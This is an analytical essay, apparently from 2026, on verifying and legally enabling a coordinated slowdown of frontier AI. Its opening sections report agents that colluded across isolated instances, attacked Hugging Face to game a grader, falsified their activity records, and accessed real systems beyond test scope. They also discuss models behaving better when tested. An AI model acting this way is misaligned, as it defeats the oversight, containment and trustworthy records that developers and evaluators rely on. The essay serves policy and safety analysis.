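On 8 July OpenAI began a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of AI agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them still exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which was outside their tasks.

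Faults in the test gave many of the agents impossible tasks. They looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated grader worked. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but they joined because they expected it to help the group. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on their shared message board during the attack quickly took part. Activity fell on 12 July after many of the agents' runs ended, and the investigators don't know why so many ended at once.

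Other companies have reason to treat the July incident as evidence about their own models, because they also train models by rewarding high scores. The safety organisation Apollo Research reports in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its work with OpenAI has shown that models can increasingly favour satisfying a grader over doing what a user asked as this training continues. But the agents in July were pursuing a test score, not power, so the incident can't show how often a more capable group would pursue something worse.

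The investigation also had limits. It depended on OpenAI's invitation, whereas the Ozone Trends Panel could study the atmosphere without one from DuPont. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety group, and they had six days on OpenAI's premises. They relied on AI agents, which often made mistakes, to read most of about 1,300 very long records. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some drafting and editing decisions, though they stood by their conclusions.

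METR has since set out what a fuller investigation should cover. According to The Decoder, investigators would try to trace misbehaviour to the particular training that reinforced it, and test whether the company's remedy dealt with the cause. METR thinks this could take weeks or months.

### How rivals responded

On 30 July, less than three weeks after the attack, Anthropic reported that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. A testing partner had connected the models to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also attributes the incidents to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

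The company had found these incidents by searching about 141,000 records of its models' activity. In August, it was collecting records to show METR, which had not yet read any, when it noticed some that its search had missed. These contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

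Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a further case, which shows that the problem wasn't limited to OpenAI. In nine of 43 test runs by the British government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off, so the result doesn't show how often the public version would do this. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that AI companies could no longer guarantee that their agents would stay inside test environments.

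AI developers therefore share more evidence than the CFC producers did for most of the 1970s and 1980s. They also have less need for a scientist like DuPont's McFarland to persuade managers. Senior figures at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta signed the employees' petition, *Pacing the Frontier*. Their signatures show wide agreement that a danger exists, but people still disagree greatly about its size and timing.

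### How large is the danger?

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI with human feedback, has long considered the risk of an AI takeover high. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The July attack is an unusually clear example of that behaviour.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, also expect AI to be transformative. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how slowly people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. They consider benchmark scores a poor guide to AI's usefulness in real work, because benchmarks mostly cover what is easy to test. They would rather make society more resilient than try to keep the technology in a few hands.

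Expert opinion on the danger was already divided in 2023. In a survey that year of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI able to outperform people at everything would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction (cited in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025).

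Such differences can prevent a pact even when both companies want to avoid disaster. Suppose a delay would cost each of two companies 5 percent of its value. One thinks the delay would reduce its chance of ruin by ten percentage points, which makes the benefit twice the cost. The other expects a reduction of only one point, which makes the benefit a fifth of the cost, so it would refuse even if it trusted the first company completely.

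Some evidence could narrow the gap. Christiano's side should worry less if much more capable models stopped gaming their grading, even when they had good opportunities and cheating was hard to detect. This would be persuasive if outsiders with full access found it across several generations of such models. A year without visible cheating wouldn't be enough, because a model that games its grading can also look well behaved.

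Narayanan and Kapoor should worry more if AI begins to improve as fast on open-ended work as on gradable tasks. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled doesn't settle whether this is happening, because it concerned well-specified tasks. A serious attack by escaped agents would also count against their view, because such agents could act without slow organisations adopting them first. They could fairly reply that better defences against human hackers would stop many of these agents too.

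People on either side can support outside checks, which produce this evidence and require much less sacrifice than a slowdown. Someone who thinks institutions will set the pace has less reason to accept a long delay.

### What can an outsider check?

Governments could count CFC production from factory records, and scientists could measure the gas in the air. A training run leaves no comparable trace, because a developer can train a model in the same data centre that serves its customers, and a rival can't easily tell the two uses apart. Even someone who has the finished model can't work out what values it holds by reading its parameters.

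Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this kind of testing couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also miss the dangers of using a model inside the company and any weaknesses in the company's own controls. A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested, a problem METR (2026) had raised in its review of an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6.

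Embedded evaluators can look at much more, but with less certainty on some questions than on others:

| Question | What they could examine | What they might still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Has the company delayed training? | Computing records and staff accounts | A project that the company hides from them |
| Do its monitors catch misbehaving agents? | The monitors themselves, by trying to evade them | A method of evasion they didn't try |
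| Did training reward bad behaviour? | Training data and earlier versions of the model | Effects that appear only in new situations |
| Would the model misbehave if it had a real chance? | Test results, written reasoning and internal workings | A model that behaves well only in tests |

To agree on a pace, developers mainly need to answer the question about delays, which is probably the easiest. But they can't tell whether that pace is slow enough without answering the hardest question, the one about real misbehaviour.

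False records can also mislead evaluators. In July, the agents tried to falsify the records of their actions to fool the automated grader. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7 percent of the records they evaluated, all on a small scale. In their reasoning, the agents mentioned deceiving the grader, not people, but human investigators rely on the same records.

### How far have Anthropic and OpenAI opened their doors?

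Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto the team's publications, but it can require the removal of some sensitive information.

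Anthropic's cuts to the November report on its research pace showed that the right to remove information matters a great deal. But METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know what kinds of evidence are missing even though they can't check them.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the company's controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and has provisionally agreed to another test of the company's monitoring, similar to a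 recent one. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November |
| Access | Employee-like access for METR, with internal tools | Selected models, data and systems, depending on the assessment |
| Conversations with staff | Part of METR's work on the November report | Restricted, mostly to approved employees |
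| Publication | No veto, but some redactions | Redaction of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Critics say the programme falls short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could easily deter somebody with a complaint about the company.

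Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors and the fact that it invited them voluntarily. He still thinks OpenAI has retreated from Altman's pledge, because it presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord without mentioning the pledge. His reading is fair, though a pilot could grow into what Altman promised.

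An agreement on the pace of AI development would depend as much on what assessors measure as on the access they get. METR has measured how fast Anthropic is improving its models, but OpenAI's four assessments cover alignment and safeguards, not speed, so Anthropic couldn't yet rely on them to learn whether OpenAI was slowing down. The arrangement could be extended fairly easily, because METR now works inside both companies and might confirm to each that the other had kept a promise without revealing the other's secrets. Google and Meta also have some experience of such assessments, having joined Anthropic and OpenAI in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk of agents going rogue inside AI companies.

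### METR's verdict on Anthropic's safety case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses whether the company's own models might cause a catastrophe. On misalignment, it argues that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that their known faults should do little harm. It also argues that undetected severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent most catastrophes if a model did misbehave. Anthropic concluded that the risk was low.

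Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

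The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the deep access METR's team received later. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it, which is to the company's credit because the verdict was unflattering.

The low risk estimate depends on the models' limited capabilities, which is more troubling than the estimate itself, because such a safety case gets weaker with every better model. METR thinks Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as before. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had rated a similar risk "very low" for the models of summer 2025. The change to "low" is only one of wording, but it is in the direction one would expect.

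In a separate review, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. If a future pact required companies to slow down at such a threshold, an outside party would need to decide when each company had crossed it.

### Could governments count chips instead?

Embedded evaluators need a company's cooperation, and American companies can't expect to send them to Chinese rivals. Proposals for an international agreement therefore focus on hardware. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from a concentrated supply chain, so they are easier to track than software.

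Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. This is far stricter than Amodei's pacing. The coalition would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ calculations, and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 66 times the upper limit.

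Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. A rough calculation shows what 16 chips could do in secret, if each performed 5 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second:

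1. Together they would perform 16 × 5 × 10¹⁴ = 8 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second.
2. They would reach the lower limit of 10²² in 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks.
3. They would reach the upper limit of 10²⁴ in a hundred times as long, or about four years.

The chip rule would therefore enforce the ban on large runs much better than the approval requirement for medium ones. Anyone trying to evade the ban could link many small clusters, but would then have more chips, buildings and people to hide.

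Inside monitored facilities, inspectors would check whether chips were training new models or running existing ones. They would need continuing physical access at first. Scher and colleagues want the coalition to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, which would allow more safe uses with fewer inspections. Those mechanisms still need development, and rival governments have no agreement under which they could test the whole system.

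A limit on training would also gradually become less effective, because better methods let developers build a more capable model with the same number of calculations. Scher and colleagues would restrict some research as well, and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Checking research would be much harder than counting chips, because a few researchers can develop an idea without a data centre. Automated research makes it harder still, since a company can use an existing model to design the next one. An inspector who sees only that the chips are running a model could mistake this for serving customers.

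Countries would also need to agree on when to relax the limits. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) finds that the easiest conditions to verify tend to be poor measures of safety. Everyone can tell when five years have passed, but that doesn't mean AI has become safe. A council of experts could judge safety more accurately, but governments might dispute its verdict. Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the later conditions. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they halted experiments until a conference could decide what should follow.

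Finke would let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began building one. If construction gets faster, four months may be too long to wait.

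## May AI developers lawfully agree, and who would hold them to it?

Even if Anthropic and OpenAI could check each other perfectly, they might break the law by agreeing to train new models more slowly. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American law from 1890, forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat rivals' agreements to limit production much like price-fixing, because scarcity raises prices. An agreement to hold back a better product has a similar effect, since customers pay the same price for a worse one.

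A good motive rarely makes an agreement between competitors lawful. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to careless design and unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to weigh that argument. It held that Congress had chosen competition, and that anyone who thought competition too dangerous for a particular trade should ask Congress for an exception. AI developers that want to slow down together because racing is dangerous are in much the same position as the engineers.

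Companies have more freedom to set shared standards, because buyers gain from knowing that a product is safe, and courts weigh that benefit against any loss of competition. But a standard can shut out a rival. In 1980 makers of steel tubing for electrical wires packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with people recruited to vote against plastic tubing, which they called a fire hazard. They won the vote, but a maker of plastic tubing sued and won in the Supreme Court in 1988.

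Joint appeals to government are the safest kind of cooperation. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has protected rivals who lobby together, even for a law that would reduce competition. AI companies can therefore jointly ask Congress to slow them all down, even where a private agreement to slow down would be illegal.

### How carmakers held back pollution controls

By the early 1950s, scientists had linked the smog over Los Angeles to car exhaust. American carmakers began working together on the problem through their trade association in 1953, and in 1955 they agreed to share patents on pollution controls without charging one another. This looked like the cooperation that many people now want from AI companies, since no carmaker could keep a useful invention from the others.

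On 10 January 1969, the Justice Department sued the association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It alleged that they had agreed not to compete on pollution controls and to install them only on dates that suited them all. One device, which recycles fumes from inside the engine, was already on new cars in California. The government alleged that the companies agreed in 1961 not to fit it in the rest of the country until the 1963 models.

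The government also alleged that in early 1964 the carmakers agreed to tell California that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. That June the state approved four devices from outside manufacturers, and this approval made controls compulsory on the 1966 models. The carmakers then found that they could meet the earlier date with their own designs.

The companies settled the case in the autumn of 1969. They paid no fine and admitted nothing, but they promised not to restrain one another's work on pollution controls, to license their existing patents free of charge to anyone who asked, and to limit the joint statements they made to regulators. Because there was no trial, the conspiracy remains an allegation. Even so, the companies' change of date in 1964 is a good reason to distrust an industry when its members jointly say that something can't be done sooner.

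The European case is better documented because the companies admitted their part. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which a car can reduce by spraying a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust. Using more fluid removes more nitrogen oxides but requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held regular technical meetings, and between June 2009 and October 2014 they coordinated the size of their AdBlue tanks and how far a car could go between refills. Each company could then be fairly sure that the others wouldn't clean exhaust better than the law required.

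On 8 July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on limits to technical development, without price fixing or customer sharing. The Commission also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, such as a standard filler neck for the AdBlue tank.

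In both cases the alleged harm came from companies treating a minimum as a maximum. AI developers could do the same. If they all agreed that using 25 percent of their computing power for safety was enough, a company that had planned to use 35 percent would have less reason to do so. A joint limit on pace would differ because it would delay the dangerous product rather than the safeguard. That distinction is morally sensible, but after the engineers' case a court might not accept it as a defence.

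Companies can also attract an investigation by agreeing to do more. In 2019 the Justice Department, under President Trump, investigated Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen after they promised California that they would meet stricter emissions standards than the administration wanted. The department closed the investigation in early 2020 without taking action.

### The subscribers' suit

On 18 September 2026, six days after the AI leaders endorsed a slower pace, four paying subscribers to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They say that an agreement to improve these products more slowly makes their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

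The plaintiffs rely on public statements and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) quotes their claim that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer, his rivals' replies as the acceptance, and his request for an antitrust waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The three companies had been discussing a new body to set common safety standards, according to a report by The Information cited in International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026).

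The subscribers oppose private agreements between the companies. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that leaving AI safety to deals between profit-seeking companies "could kill us all". The subscribers accept that any company may slow down alone, and they don't object to the companies asking for regulation or for an exemption. They also don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

The suit has two obvious weaknesses. First, the plaintiffs must show an actual agreement, and four men who praised a slower pace without naming a speed or a date may not have made one. Lehane's statement is probably more useful to the plaintiffs than the essay because it shows the companies were talking privately, though talks about safety standards are not necessarily talks about pace. Second, there is no obvious loss, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both released record-breaking models since September.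 The companies' best defence may be that nothing had slowed down, but that would be awkward to argue because they had promised the public the opposite.

A successful claim could still be expensive, because the Sherman Act lets plaintiffs recover three times their loss. If a pact made each of 10 million subscriptions worth $1 a month less for a year, the loss would be $120 million and the damages $360 million. The plaintiffs could collect the whole sum from any one of the companies. They also want a court order against the alleged agreement. If the companies do intend to slow down together, that order might worry them more than the damages.

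### Is the request for a waiver a ruse?

Amodei wanted the government to mediate talks between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman saw no need to wait for a waiver before starting work on safety.

Regulators alone couldn't grant a complete waiver. The Justice Department can tell companies by letter that it doesn't intend to sue over a planned project, but the letter wouldn't stop customers or state governments from suing. Congress could pass a law to stop those suits, though it wouldn't bind the European Commission.

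The Defense Production Act comes close to giving AI developers a lawful way to agree to slow down. It lets the President sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and companies that follow one have a defence against antitrust suits. The government used it in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic. AI developers could use it only if the President wanted them to slow down.

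The response in Washington has mostly been hostile. Senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026 (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but no exemption had become law by the time the subscribers sued. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one for such powerful companies. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration later called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

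Critics of monopoly, unusually, agree with the administration. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse", but also suggests how to organise safety talks in the meantime.

The charge fits some kinds of cooperation better than others. The leading companies could use common standards to exclude smaller rivals, as the steel tubing makers did. A joint slowdown is a poor way to keep rivals out, because it gives them time to catch up. But it could also save the leaders money, so they have a selfish reason to want it. Law360 describes the exemption that companies sought as "broad", whereas Amodei had asked for a narrow one. Congress could address much of the suspicion by making any exemption expire after a year or two, requiring a government official to attend the talks, and barring discussion of prices and customers.

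The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether a coordinated slowdown should count as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department and the FTC last issued guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. They were working on new ones by July 2026, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026).

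*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) favours a law instead, so that fear of antitrust suits doesn't deter legitimate work on AI security. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks companies can already lawfully do more joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Guidance would probably be enough for sharing test methods or reports of accidents. It is less likely to be enough for a joint limit on the pace of development, because judges needn't follow guidance and subscribers could sue anyway.

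### What companies may do without a waiver

The risks below are rough judgements based on the American cases, and the details of any real plan would matter.

| Action | Legal risk | Would it slow AI development? |
|---|---|---|
| One company delays its own model, whatever its rivals do | Very low | Yes, at that company |
| Rivals jointly ask for a law that limits them all | Very low | Only if the law passes |
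| Rivals share test methods and reports of dangerous incidents | Low, if they leave out prices and release plans | No |
| An open standards body sets minimum safeguards | Low to moderate | Perhaps a little |
| Rivals privately exchange training or release dates | High | Possibly |
| Rivals agree on a joint delay or a maximum pace | High | Yes |

Developers can therefore mostly cooperate on safety fixes now, but joint restraint is legally risky. Anthropic's delay to pretraining is in the safest category because the company announced it as its own decision and didn't make it depend on anyone else. A public offer to slow down if OpenAI did the same would be riskier. In 2006 the FTC acted against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive used a call with financial analysts to describe the terms on which it would end a price war.

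Embedded evaluators could also cause a legal problem if they work for several companies. If METR privately assured OpenAI that Anthropic was holding back a model, and then gave Anthropic the same assurance about OpenAI, a court might see METR as the go-between in an illegal agreement. METR could instead publish what it finds at each company without much risk, which would also be more useful to everyone else.

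### Who would enforce a promise?

A lawful agreement still needs someone to punish a company that breaks it. The biologists depended on NIH grants, and members of Congress were writing bills to control them. DuPont faced the threat of US regulation and then a treaty with trade restrictions. No single funder has as much power over AI developers as NIH had over the biologists, and the White House accord is voluntary.

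In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. He is right that the evaluators have no such backing, but publicity alone has some effect, as the yearly reports on carmakers' emergency brakes suggest. The FTC can also act against companies that deceive their customers, and shareholders can sue over false statements. A company would therefore take a legal risk by lying about keeping its promises, but a much smaller one by openly abandoning them.

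President Trump has made a federal law seem less likely. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they don't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

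In September 2025, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced models to a federal testing programme or pay at least $1 million a day. Hawley therefore wants strict rules for AI companies, though he refuses to let them write their own. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that people outside Anthropic responded coolly to Amodei's outline for a law.

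Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, as Parekh notes, and several of their leaders have called for sweeping action on AI. They would still need the President's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to enact a law. But a hostile president doesn't always prevent regulation. Ronald Reagan was in office both when the threat of CFC regulation receded and when the United States signed the Montreal Protocol. The evidence of danger changed in between, and AI companies that expect a similar change have a reason to act early.

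California's law on frontier AI, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. Business groups complain about conflicting local rules. *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (Tomkowitz, 2026), testimony to New York City's council, argues that the new state law might make the city's own proposals unnecessary. President Trump has also opposed state rules, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them.

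Under the California law, a developer can make a promise binding without any agreement with its rivals. If Anthropic put its 14-day wait into its published framework, the state could penalise it for using a new model sooner. But the company could change the framework later if it published its reasons. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small for Anthropic, which took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at that rate. None of these laws limits how fast a company may improve its models.

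On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Four days later, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026).

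Four companies therefore face one suit for allegedly agreeing to slow down and another for refusing to stop, and both sets of plaintiffs quote public statements by the companies' leaders. If the nonprofits won, a court order would restrain five rivals at once, so none of them would need to trust the others or ask for a waiver, but that is a lot to expect from a law about unfair business practices. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) uses "regulatory debt" for the problems that build up when a government relies on laws written for other purposes, and calls for Congress to create a new expert agency instead.

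California's suit is narrower and may be more effective, because it concerns a particular attack that has already happened. Even the fear of losing gives OpenAI and its competitors a reason to improve their containment. But OpenAI has less reason to slow down if it thinks containment is enough.

Courts may also be too slow for either kind of case. The Justice Department sued the American carmakers about 16 years after their alleged conspiracy began, and the European Commission fined the German companies almost seven years after their conduct ended. In September, Amodei was warning about the following six to twelve months.
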